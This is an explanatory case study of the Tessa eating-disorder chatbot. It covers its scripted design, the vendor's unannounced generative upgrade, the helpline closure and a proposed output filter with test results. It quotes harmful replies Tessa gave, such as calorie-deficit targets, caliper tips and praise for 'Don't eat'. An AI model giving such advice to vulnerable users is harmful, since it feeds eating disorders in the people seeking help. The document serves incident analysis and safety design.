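# The Tessa eating-disorder chatbot as a case study in AI deployment failure

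## What Tessa was and what happened in 2023

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest US nonprofit devoted to eating disorders, offered on its website from February 2022. University researchers wrote it to teach a short prevention course, and the San Francisco company Cass, formerly X2AI, ran it on its software platform. In 2023 NEDA told its helpline staff that it was closing the service and moving to Tessa. Two months later, on 30 May, it took Tessa offline after two women published conversations in which the chatbot had given them weight-loss advice even though they had mentioned an eating disorder. Writers on AI safety and digital health have cited the case since, but they draw quite different lessons from it.

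### Why ordinary diet advice can do harm

Eating disorders such as anorexia, bulimia and binge eating disorder are common and sometimes fatal. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that about 9% of Americans have one at some point in their lives and that eating disorders cause more than 10,000 deaths a year. Only about a fifth of people with an eating disorder get formal help.

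A doctor might reasonably tell a healthy adult who wants to lose weight to count calories, eat somewhat less than they burn and weigh themselves weekly. In a person with an eating disorder, those habits can be part of the illness. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, said in the New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) that any focus on deliberate weight loss encourages the disorder, and compared it to telling an alcoholic that a few drinks are fine. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, explained why in the same article. Treatment teaches patients to trust their bodies' signals about eating. Calorie counting replaces those signals with external rules, so a patient who is trying to lose weight is working against the treatment. Some people also fixate on weight control so strongly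 that they take harmless nutrition advice to an extreme.

Body size does not reliably show who is at risk. Conason pointed out that most people with eating disorders are not underweight, and that gaining weight can be a sign that treatment is working, though patients often find it very hard to bear. Someone who writes that they have gained weight and hate their body may therefore be a patient in recovery.

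### How the researchers built it

Tessa's course, Body Positive, came out of an older online program called Student Bodies, which used cognitive behavioral therapy (a treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going). Student Bodies had worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users, but moderators cost too much to use with large numbers of people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's attempt to replace the moderator with a chatbot. NEDA had funded the team since 2018. The researchers wrote the course for women aged 18 to 30 who had strong worries about weight and shape but no eating disorder. They used a screening survey to exclude volunteers who had a disorder, and told them where to get help, including NEDA's helpline.

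The course had an introduction and eight conversations, with a suggested pace of two conversations a week. They covered topics including the ideal of thinness, the media, critical comments, exercise, bingeing and healthy eating. The team kept each message to the length of a text message.

Tessa's developers chose to make it a rule-based chatbot, which means that people wrote every reply in advance, along with the rules that decide which reply follows which message. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) describes the result as a decision tree, in which the user's answer determines what comes next. A generative chatbot, such as ChatGPT, composes each reply from patterns it has learned from a large body of text, so nobody has read the reply before the user does. Chan and colleagues thought the rule-based method gave them control but made conversations rigid, while the generative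 method allowed fluid conversations but required data and technical skill that most researchers do not have. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the Washington University psychologist who helped lead the team, later gave another reason in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), saying they knew that AI "isn't ready for this population".

Tessa's replies were scripted, but not all of them were safe. When Tessa asked users to name a small healthy eating goal, one answered, "Don't eat." Tessa responded with the praise scripted for any answer and told the user to take a moment for a pat on the back. The team changed the line to thank users for thinking about the question. This removed the praise for not eating, but Chan and colleagues concede that the new reply still did not address the user's answer.

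Two parts of Tessa went beyond a plain script, and both came from the vendor. One was a proprietary AI algorithm that classified users' messages as positive, negative or unsure, so that the script could reply differently to each. It made mistakes, once classifying "No, sorry" as a yes. The other was a set of ready-made modules from X2AI's wider platform, triggered by certain words. There was one for crises and one for cursing. When a user wrote that she was "only hurting myself" by talking badly about her body, the crisis module asked whether she had thought about taking her life, and the conversation kept repeating itself until she typed "I broke the bot" and left. The researchers then switched off the triggers unrelated to the course, but kept the crisis module in case it caught a real emergency.

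Because of these additions, Chan and colleagues wrote that Tessa "should be considered as a hybrid model". *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, published in August 2023, concludes from the same algorithm that Tessa was never truly rule-based. The algorithm sometimes picked the wrong reply, but it could pick only from replies that a person had written, so a chatbot built this way could not have made up a daily calorie target.

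Tessa's dependence on a shared platform was more important for what followed. X2AI sold a chatbot that clients could tailor to their own purposes. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* reports that one US health system had used the company's general chatbot, Tess, to support weight-management goals in adolescents with symptoms of prediabetes. There is no evidence that this material ended up in Tessa, but the example shows that weight loss was a legitimate goal for some of the platform's clients. If the scripted Tessa proved effective, Chan and colleagues wanted to eventually use its transcripts to develop an AI-driven version.

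### From the launch to the closing of the helpline

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, after a clinical trial with favorable results. NEDA intended the chatbot for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already had one. Cass ran the service and charged NEDA nothing. More than 5,000 people used Tessa in its first 15 months on the site.

Later in 2022, Cass added a generative AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michiel Rauws, the company's founder and chief executive, called it an "enhanced question and answer feature" and part of a systems upgrade. From then on, Tessa could generate answers that nobody had written in advance. NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to this change. NEDA received at least one complaint about Tessa's food advice that year.

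Meanwhile, NEDA's helpline was in trouble. It had answered calls, texts and online messages since 1999, and nearly 70,000 people contacted it in 2022. A handful of paid staff trained and supervised the volunteers, who numbered between 90 and 165 at any one time, according to NEDA. Demand had more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of the people contacting the helpline were suicidal or described abuse. One volunteer remembered a suicidal 11-year-old girl whose parents had told her they "didn't believe in eating disorders". She was well outside the group the researchers had written Tessa for.

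The staff were burning out, and they organized. Abbie Harper, one of them, gives the union's side in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). In the summer of 2022 they first petitioned management for more staff, training and chances of promotion, but not higher pay. NEDA declined to recognize their union voluntarily, so they asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, to hold a vote. The NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023) shows that in the count on 17 March 2023, four of the five eligible workers had voted for the union and none against, with one void ballot. The board certified the union on 27 March.

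Four days later, on 31 March, NEDA's board chair, Geoff Craddock, told staff on a video call that NEDA would wind down the helpline. In a recording obtained by NPR, he spoke of "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". Volunteers received an email the same day saying that NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology" and describing Tessa as a "moderated, fully automated resource". According to Harper, NEDA also offered volunteers a role as "testers" of the chatbot.

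NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the closure. Its managers pointed to the legal risk of having volunteers without crisis training handle emergencies, to new duties to report abuse and self-harm, and to rising insurance premiums. They also pointed to delays, since the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and some people waited 6 to 11 days. Harper called the closure "union busting, plain and simple". Her strongest evidence is the timing, because the pressures NEDA described had been building for years and the announcement came within a week of certification. But the NLRB never ruled on the matter. The NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) shows that the union filed a charge on 3 April, alleging unlawful dismissal and refusal to bargain, and that the NLRB approved the charge's withdrawal on 31 May. On the same day, it approved the withdrawal of a second charge, which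 an individual had filed over discipline.

### The last week of May

The dispute reached a national audience on 24 May, when NPR broadcast Kate Wells's report *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders* (Wells, 2023). In it, Fitzsimmons-Craft warned that Tessa was not "an open-ended tool" and could not listen to people as the helpline had. Wells also assured listeners that Tessa had a limited number of possible responses and could not "go off the rails" as ChatGPT might. According to Cass's account of the upgrade, that had stopped being true months earlier.

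The coverage led people to try the chatbot on NEDA's website. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Tessa received about 28,000 messages over the Memorial Day weekend, which ended on Monday 29 May.

Sharon Maxwell, a San Diego consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, was one of the people who tried Tessa. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, it gave her a list of ideas that included "healthy eating habits". She asked for details, and it gave her advice on losing weight. It said she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and 500 to 1,000 fewer than she burned. These are conventional dieting figures, based on the old rule of thumb that losing a pound of fat takes a deficit of 3,500 calories, or 500 a day for a week. Tessa also recommended that she weigh herself weekly and track her body measurements,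 and it mentioned skinfold calipers, which pinch the skin to estimate body fat. When Maxwell replied that she had used calipers when she was ill, Tessa suggested where she could buy some.

Maxwell described the conversation on social media on 29 May, and NEDA at first denied it. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reported that NEDA officials called her claims a lie in their own post, which Maxwell said they deleted after she sent them screenshots.

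Conason got much the same result when she tested Tessa herself. She told it that she had gained weight, hated her body and had an eating disorder. It still advised her to note the calories she ate and to aim for a "safe daily calorie deficit". Her test is in one respect more telling than Maxwell's, because she had said that she had an eating disorder, which should have ruled out this advice, whereas Maxwell told the New York Times that she had asked specific questions about healthy eating and weight loss.

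On 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. It conceded in its statement that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful and unrelated to the program".

Maxwell pointed out that nobody outside Cass and NEDA could tell how many people had received such replies. Rauws said that the feature had departed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time and that its answers carried disclaimers; the weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. He did not say what the 0.1% was a share of, but if he meant that weekend's messages, it would be about 28. Maxwell and Conason were both testing Tessa and knew the subject well, so their conversations show what it would say to a person with an eating disorder, but not how such advice affected someone who was ill and came for help. The nearest thing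 to evidence of that effect is a secondhand account from Joanna Kandel, who runs the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. She told the New York Times that her charity's helpline had taken calls from people whom Tessa had badly upset.

### What became of Tessa and the helpline

On 7 June Thompson issued a statement saying that NEDA had tried to share news about the helpline and about Tessa, and that "the two separate decisions may have become conflated which caused confusion". She added that NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. This is partly right, since Tessa had run alongside the helpline for more than a year and Fitzsimmons-Craft also said her team had never designed it as a replacement. But NEDA itself had linked the two decisions. Craddock announced the end of the helpline and the transition to Tessa together, and the email to volunteers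 did the same.

NEDA planned to bring the chatbot back but gave no date. Thompson told the Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had rechecked all its content. The newspaper expected the chatbot to return, but not the human staff. In KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, Thompson promised that Tessa would return without the weight-loss advice.

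The helpline stayed closed even though its supposed successor was offline. The dismissed staff received severance payments, according to Harper's *We organized our nonprofit and lost our jobs* (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2025). Another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, took over the telephone number. Its *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) says that calls to the number go to the Alliance's own line, where licensed therapists answer. By April 2025, NEDA's *Get Help* page was sending people who wanted to talk to someone to three outside helplines, including the Alliance's. NEDA's home page, which the organization last changed in October 2026, has a help menu that offers a screening test, a treatment finder and advice for friends and relatives, but lists neither a helpline nor Tessa.

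## Was the vendor's update to blame?

The vendor's generative AI upgrade was probably the source of Tessa's calorie advice. It is less certain who knew about the upgrade, and it may have nothing to do with a complaint that NEDA received in 2022. Most people who cite Tessa say that researchers built and tested a safe chatbot, the vendor added generative AI without telling NEDA, and the chatbot then started giving diet advice. The Wall Street Journal opened its June 2023 report with that account, and *When Chatbots Go Rogue*, a podcast from the law firm Kelley Drye, repeated it.

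### NEDA's account and Cass's reply

NEDA's explanation changed during the first week. In HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), Thompson said Tessa had been "attacked" and had somehow strayed from its approved responses. Cass had told her that bad actors were trying to trick it. Rauws said traffic had risen by 600%, and that some people tested Tessa out of concern while others engaged in "nefarious activity".

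Maxwell asked Tessa ordinary questions, though some other users may well have been trying to trick it. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", and Tessa said yes. It had already introduced itself as an AI-powered chatbot for people "struggling with eating disorders". The researchers had written Tessa for people without eating disorders, so they are unlikely to have written that introduction.

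On Sunday 4 June, Thompson told The New York Times that NEDA was still "waiting for an explanation" of how the content had got into "a closed program". Fitzsimmons-Craft told Wired that the advice was not part of her team's program and that she did not know how it had got there. After Rauws described the upgrade to reporters, Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA "did not and would not have approved" it, according to Michigan Public.

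NEDA's behavior in May fits this. Its officials publicly called Maxwell's claims a lie, which would have been reckless if they had known that Tessa could compose its own answers. NEDA's board chair had called Tessa "AI-assisted technology" in March, but that does not show he knew about the upgrade, because the researchers' own version already used the vendor's algorithm to classify messages.

Rauws replied that NEDA's contract covered the change. Neither The Wall Street Journal nor Michigan Public quotes the contract, so readers cannot check his claim. He and Thompson could both be right, since a contract can allow a vendor to upgrade its software without requiring it to announce each upgrade. In that case, NEDA would have accepted a term without understanding what it allowed.

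On safety, he told The Wall Street Journal that Cass had restricted the feature's data to authoritative sources, that its answers came with disclaimers, and that the company fixed flaws in less than an hour when users pointed them out. The restriction to authoritative sources would not have kept out the advice Maxwell received, because it was conventional advice for healthy adults who want to lose weight, which even reputable sources give but which is wrong for Tessa's users.

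The disclaimers did not help much either. A user whom Tessa told to consult a healthcare provider still had the calorie target. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* called this defense "pretty weak". *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which Fitzsimmons-Craft co-wrote, applies a stricter standard, under which a disclaimer is not sufficient if the reply still contains harmful advice. The researchers put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models did worst at avoiding generalized diet and health advice and at not encouraging disordered behavior, and they refused to answer only 0.04% of the time. Newer generative models still make Tessa's mistake, which suggests that adding a generative model to Tessa was risky whether or not NEDA had agreed to it.

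In his defense, Rauws said that the AI-generated answers carried disclaimers and gave the weight-loss advice as an example, so he accepted that the generative feature had produced that advice. He and NEDA dispute whether Cass had permission to add the feature.

The original chatbot's design suggests how the upgrade could have done this. Chan and colleagues write that the function that recognized users' questions came from X2AI's wider platform, and that Tessa answered most unexpected questions with a stock reply such as "I don't have an answer to that yet". Users found this frustrating. If Cass's "enhanced question and answer feature" replaced the older function, as its name suggests, users would have received fluent answers instead of stock replies, which Cass could sincerely have regarded as an improvement.

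### The complaints before May 2023

In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorder charity in Massachusetts. Michigan Public reports that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and, the next time she was hungry between meals, to choose a "healthy" snack such as fruit instead of a bag of chips. Ostroff thought this encouraged the "diet culture" that eating-disorder treatment tries to undo. The text was quickly removed.

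Rauws says this was "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it and that it was not part of their rule-based program. If both are right, someone outside her team added the diet advice, and neither the company running the chatbot nor the researchers who designed it has said who.

The vendor's platform is one possible source. X2AI's general chatbot, Tess, had a ready-made module called "Depression diet", which *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* describes as 27 messages of nutrition information and eating tips. The company therefore kept prewritten food advice for other purposes, though nobody has shown that any of it reached Tessa. Rauws may also have been mistaken, and the generative feature may have written the snack advice. Cass added that feature after February 2022, but the published accounts do not say whether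 that was before or after October. The advice could also have come from a later edit to the course, which had a session on healthy eating. Chan and colleagues mention that the platform let their team change Tessa's content without the company's help, so at least two organizations could edit it.

Rauws described another case, from early 2023. This time, he said, the generative feature had given an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, and Cass had dealt with it right away after NEDA notified the company. He declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. Thompson said she did not know which case he meant.

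If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA saw the feature fail months before Maxwell did, though they may have mistaken the answer for a badly written script. But his account is more damaging to Cass, because it means the company knew by early 2023 that its generative feature could break an eating-disorder charity's guidelines, corrected that one answer, and left the feature running.

If Cass had never added generative AI, Tessa would almost certainly not have given Maxwell a calorie target, but it might still have told Ostroff to swap her chips for fruit. Ostroff did not think the distinction between rule-based and generative AI mattered to users: "It doesn't matter if it's rule-based [AI] or generative, it's all fat-phobic". But it matters for prevention, because removing the generative feature would have dealt with the calorie advice, while preventing the snack advice required someone to know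 what text was in Tessa and who had approved it.

### Entry 545 in the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the database, reviews every submission, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Reports about the same event share one number. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an event in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and proposes a separate category, "issues", for cases in which there is only a risk of such an event.

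The AI Incident Database's *Incident 545* dates the Tessa incident to 29 May 2023, the day of Maxwell's post, and collects 46 reports. It lists Cass as the alleged developer, NEDA and Cass as the alleged deployers, and people with eating disorders as those harmed. Listing Cass twice is sensible because the company both supplied the software and ran the service.

The entry also has machine-assigned labels from a classification scheme developed at MIT. They give the cause as "AI", the intent as "unintentional", the timing as "post-deployment" and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". Each is defensible, but someone who read only the labels would not learn that there had been an upgrade.

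The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the scheme offers only three options for the cause of an incident, which are human, AI and other. "AI" is correct in that software produced the advice, but people at Cass had decided to add that software. Intent is similarly hard to label, because Cass intended the upgrade but nobody intended the advice. "Post-deployment" applies whether a chatbot was faulty at launch or somebody changed it afterwards, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* shows that the vast majority of incidents get this label anyway. "Lack of capability" fits poorly because Tessa's diet advice was competent but wrong for the person asking.

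The articles filed under the entry are more informative and include those in which Rauws described the upgrade, but they contradict one another. One from Futurism says the helpline was bringing back its human staff, which never happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. Atherton also edited entry 545.

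### Conflicting descriptions in research papers

Researchers disagree about what kind of chatbot Tessa was. In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) treat it as based on a large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. They write that NEDA deployed it after recognizing what such models could do. That order is wrong, because NEDA launched the scripted version first and says it never knew about the generative part.

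Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, say the opposite, that Tessa "was not a GenAI chatbot" but "a scripted flow". One of their main sources is the early Wired article, which said Tessa "wasn't built using generative AI technologies". That was true of the version the researchers built, but Cass later added generative AI.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* comes closer when it says that Tessa was never truly rule-based, but it supports this claim with a poor example. When a user said that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Chan and colleagues list this as a prewritten reply that Tessa gave whatever the user said, so the fault was in the script. Their remedy was to use the AI algorithm to detect negative messages.

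These mistakes affect the lessons people draw. *Collective Voice* (2025) lists what is evidently Tessa's clinical trial among the few studies of eating-disorder chatbots that "move beyond rule-based" designs, and so credits a more advanced technology with the results of a largely scripted course. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary, makes the reverse mistake by citing the case to show that "flaws within AI models" can occur even after a randomized trial, although Tessa's trial did not test the generative feature. An accurate description of Tessa depends on the date, because it was largely scripted at its launch and partly generative from some point later in 2022.

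### Reddy and Reddy's filter

*Preventing Another Tessa* is the most detailed attempt to turn the case into engineering advice. Reddy and Reddy identify eight weaknesses and match each to a list of common security risks in LLM applications from the software-security organization OWASP and to a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Weakness | What Reddy and Reddy say happened with Tessa | Kind of control they match to it |
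|---|---|---|
| Weak change control | Changes to content, and vendor updates, went live without rigorous review | Approval and testing of changes |
| No screening of messages | Tessa treated questions about dieting as ordinary | Checks on input |
| No final check on replies | Calorie targets and weigh-ins reached users | Checks on output |
| No route to a human | Signs of distress did not bring in an expert | Incident response |
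| No memory of risk | Tessa judged each message separately | Audit records across a session |
| Poor monitoring | Harmful text stayed in place | Continuous monitoring and testing |
| Unvetted outside content | The vendor's text fell outside the therapy program | Supply-chain controls |
| No automatic shutdown | NEDA had to suspend Tessa by hand | Automated containment and recovery |

The entries on change control and outside content are well supported by the dispute between NEDA and Cass. Other entries are guesses based on Tessa's replies, because Cass has not published how its system worked. Rauws told The New York Times that Tessa had "a lot of guardrails", so it may have had checks that failed rather than no checks.

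Their remedy is a filter between the chatbot and the user. A list of forbidden words and patterns catches obvious cases, such as a number followed by "calories". An LLM then judges whether the request and the answer comply with a written policy that bans weight-loss advice. In the version they recommend, a single model writes an answer and adds a verdict on whether it is safe. The software withholds the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable, which engineers call failing closed. Even if the verdict is "safe", the software does a last scan for forbidden words.

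To test the design, Reddy and Reddy had GPT-4o-mini write 100 prompts, 50 seeking dieting advice or other unsafe content and 50 harmless. They ran the prompts through Gemma 2, a small Google model, and also used it as the judge. The figures below come from their results table. Time and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) are given as multiples of the unprotected chatbot's.

| Protection | Harmful prompts blocked, out of 50 | Time | Tokens |
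|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict instructions to the model | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Forbidden words | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LLM judges the request | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LLM judges the answer | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LLM judges both | 50 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| All of the above together | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Answer and verdict in one step | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The low score for strict instructions matters because telling a model what not to say is the cheapest safeguard and probably the first one a small charity would try. The perfect scores are weaker evidence. The score for the judge of requests is 47 out of 50 in the paper's text but 50 out of 50 in its table. Even a true 50 out of 50 is statistically compatible with missing up to about 6% of such prompts, and real users may write less plainly than GPT-4o-mini.

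A larger gap is that Reddy and Reddy did not report how many harmless prompts each method blocked, though they counted them. A filter that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50. The missing numbers matter a great deal for a course that discusses exercise, bingeing and healthy eating. Wang and colleagues warn that refusing all questions about food can make ordinary concerns seem like illness and deprive people of useful guidance.

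The filter would probably have stopped Tessa's advice to Maxwell and Conason, which contained calorie figures or the word "deficit". The snack advice had neither, so a word list could easily have missed it, and catching it would have depended on whether the judge recognized it as restrictive dieting. If Rauws is right that the snack advice was scripted, a simpler check would have been for an eating-disorder specialist to read the script.

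The filter would also have needed protection from the vendor. Cass ran the whole service, so a system upgrade could have altered or switched off a filter inside its platform. The one-step version is especially exposed because the same model writes the answers and checks them, so a vendor that replaces the model also replaces the check. Failing closed helps if the new model produces verdicts that the software cannot read, but not if it marks bad advice as safe. A separate check under NEDA's control, between Cass's replies and the visitors to NEDA's website, would have given better protection. Even a crude word list there would have served as an alarm, since a scripted Tessa should never have mentioned a calorie deficit.

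### What change control would have required

Change control means recording, testing and approving each change to a system before users meet it. The researchers learned why this matters after they added a reminder in January 2020 for users who had not entered an ID. Some people then could not unsubscribe, and one swore at Tessa and argued with it for 18 more lines before giving up. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended reviewing conversations regularly, even after a chatbot is "finalized", and recording every change and the reason for it.

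Cass had the most to do because it made the change. It should have told NEDA plainly that Tessa would start writing its own answers, and kept the feature off until NEDA agreed. Keeping it off looks technically feasible, since the researchers had been able to switch off platform functions that Tessa did not need. Before release, Cass also should have tested the feature with questions that NEDA's visitors were likely to ask, including the obvious case of someone with an eating disorder asking how to lose weight. When the feature broke NEDA's guidelines in early 2023, as Rauws says it did, Cass should have switched it off for NEDA and repeated the tests. Fixing a bad answer within an hour is good service, but it does not stop the feature from giving another user a different bad answer.

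NEDA needed a contract that required the vendor to give notice of changes and get NEDA's consent, and it needed a named person to give that consent. It paid nothing for Tessa, which may have left it with little bargaining power, but it could still have declined the service. It could also have asked Tessa a fixed set of questions every week, at almost no cost. Such tests can reveal unannounced changes without relying on the vendor's honesty. In The Wall Street Journal, Rich Birhanzel of the consulting firm Accenture similarly advised organizations to insist on full visibility into a chatbot's data model and to test it thoroughly.

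Waiting for complaints was a poor way to find Tessa's bad advice. Ostroff, Maxwell and Conason knew enough about eating disorders to recognize it, but ordinary users may not. When Choi and colleagues gave an LLM chatbot to 26 people with eating disorders for ten days, it sometimes gave inappropriate replies, and none of the participants questioned them. After the October complaint, NEDA should therefore have asked Cass where the offending line had come from and what else in Tessa the researchers had not written, instead of treating the problem as a single line to delete.

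The researchers were best able to answer the second question because they had the original script. Their role would have been to keep an approved copy, compare the live chatbot with it after each change, and withdraw their endorsement if the two no longer matched. They could do this only if someone told them about the changes. Six days before the shutdown, Fitzsimmons-Craft was still telling NPR's listeners that Tessa was not an open-ended tool.

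## Did the trial match live use, and who was watching?

Even without Cass's changes to Tessa, NEDA would have been relying on a clinical trial that tested something narrower than the service it offered. The trial took young women at risk of an eating disorder through a scripted course. NEDA then put the chatbot on a public website, where people who were already ill could open it and ask it anything. Some writers therefore see the update as secondary. They think NEDA's main mistakes were treating the trial as evidence for a use it had never covered and running the chatbot without anyone reading its conversations. The mismatch between the trial and the website is well documented, but much less is known about who was reading the conversations.

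### What the trial found

Fitzsimmons-Craft's team randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months (*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, 2021). The women were 21 on average and about 85% were White, according to The Hospitalist (2022).

| Outcome, chatbot compared with waiting list | At 3 months | At 6 months |
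|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | d = -0.20 | d = -0.19 |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = -0.29 | No significant difference |
| Thin-ideal internalization | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

d is the difference between the two groups' average change, divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores from person to person. The minus sign means that concerns fell more in the chatbot group. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman from the chatbot group would do better than one from the waiting list about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot had no effect.

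The odds of staying well are the chance of staying well divided by the chance of becoming ill. Suppose 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of an eating disorder, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 2.37 gives odds of about 9.5 to 1, or roughly 90%. In this example, the chatbot would have halved the number who became ill, from 20% to about 10%, but not doubled the number who stayed well. That would be a large benefit for a cheap text-message course. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval at three months is 1.37 to 4.11, which in the same example means that between 85% and 94% stayed well. The researchers wrote only that Tessa "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders.

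Tessa did not change thin-ideal internalization, which is how far a person has accepted the belief that it is best to be thin. This was one of the two risk factors the researchers had set out to reduce. Another weakness was that the comparison group was a waiting list. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board, told The Hospitalist that the study's structure was "very preliminary" because it compared Tessa with nothing rather than with another treatment. She expected the researchers to run a more demanding comparison later, but NEDA launched Tessa without waiting for one, about two months after the results appeared. Fitzsimmons-Craft called this "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen".

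### Who could use Tessa on the website

Testing a prevention course on people who are at risk but not ill is reasonable, but the results apply to a public website only if its users are similar or someone has checked how the course affects other users. NEDA advertised Tessa widely. In an Instagram post quoted by The New York Times, it invited people to chat with "a wellness chatbot" that would introduce coping skills "at your convenience". The quoted text did not limit the offer to women, to adults under 30 or to people without an eating disorder.

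Accounts conflict on whom NEDA meant to reach. According to The Wall Street Journal, NEDA offered Tessa to at-risk visitors but not to people deemed to have an eating disorder. But shortly before the launch, The Hospitalist reported Fitzsimmons-Craft as saying that NEDA would offer it both to people at high risk and to those who screened positive for an eating disorder. The reporter may have mixed up two projects. In *Rates and correlates of study enrolment and use of a chatbot*, D'Adamo, Grammer and colleagues describe a separate chatbot that the same research group had built to help people who screened positive find treatment. Whatever the policy was, it did not stop Conason from using Tessa, which continued the conversation after she said she had an eating disorder.

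A screening questionnaire would not have fully solved this. Chan and colleagues report that the one they used correctly identified 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, in which people make themselves vomit or misuse laxatives without bingeing. A service for at-risk people will therefore always have some users who are ill, and its designers need to decide what it should say to them.

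Researchers can also test chatbots directly on patients. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a trial of a chatbot called ED ESSI among people aged 16 and over who were waiting for treatment at Australian clinics. The control group read similar information online, which is a harder comparison than a waiting list. ED ESSI reduced eating-disorder symptoms. Tessa's researchers have kept closer to their original design. The registry entry for Washington University's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)* describes a trial of an adapted version of their chatbot program, now on the Wysa platform, with about 400 teenagers. The trial again excludes anyone with an eating disorder and uses a waiting list as the control. This is a reasonable way to test prevention, but it won't show how the chatbot responds to a teenager who is already ill.

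### How the designers checked Tessa's replies

Chan and colleagues had studied transcripts of Tessa's conversations, including those with people they had not screened. They reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, only 210 of whom had filled in the screening survey. The other 2,199 came through social media, so some of them probably had eating disorders.

Every month from December 2019 to May 2020, seven members of the team divided up the transcripts and read them. They marked replies that seemed wrong, discussed them at team meetings and rewrote the script. This was how they found Tessa's praise for the user whose eating goal was "Don't eat". They found a similar fault in a conversation where Tessa asked when the user had felt best about their body. The user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones," and Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognize a moment of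 confidence. Even a fully scripted chatbot could therefore encourage an eating disorder.

The checking appears to have worked. The team had made many of its changes by 10 March 2020, and when it read another 26,305 lines of user comments after that date, it found only a few minor errors. Each reviewer needed at most two hours a month to read 4,000 to 5,000 lines, and the whole team spent at most 60 hours on the checking in six months. In January 2022, a month before NEDA's launch, Chan and colleagues published their advice to keep reviewing even a "finalized" chatbot.

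The transcripts do not fill the gap left by the trial. The reviewers could judge whether a reply was sensible, but not whether it made an ill person better or worse. They were also reading conversations in which Tessa led users through a course and could only give stock answers to most unexpected questions. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* warned in 2023 that researchers cannot assume a chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade. They also cannot assume that safety checks done before the upgrade still hold.

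### Who checked Tessa after the launch?

No published account describes a routine review of Tessa's conversations after February 2022. NEDA called Tessa a "moderated" resource in its email to volunteers, but it is not clear who moderated it or how. Ostroff and Maxwell, who found the snack advice and the calorie advice, were both outsiders. Rauws says NEDA reported a bad answer in early 2023. Someone at NEDA may have found it by reading transcripts, but a user may equally have complained.

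NEDA's belief that Tessa was still a closed system also suggests that its staff were not reading many conversations. Anyone who regularly compared Tessa's replies with the script should have noticed that some were new. Cass probably did some checking, since Rauws had a figure of 0.1%, but he did not say whether the company checked routinely or only after the scandal. The quick fixes he described to The Wall Street Journal were responses to complaints, not to errors the company had found by searching.

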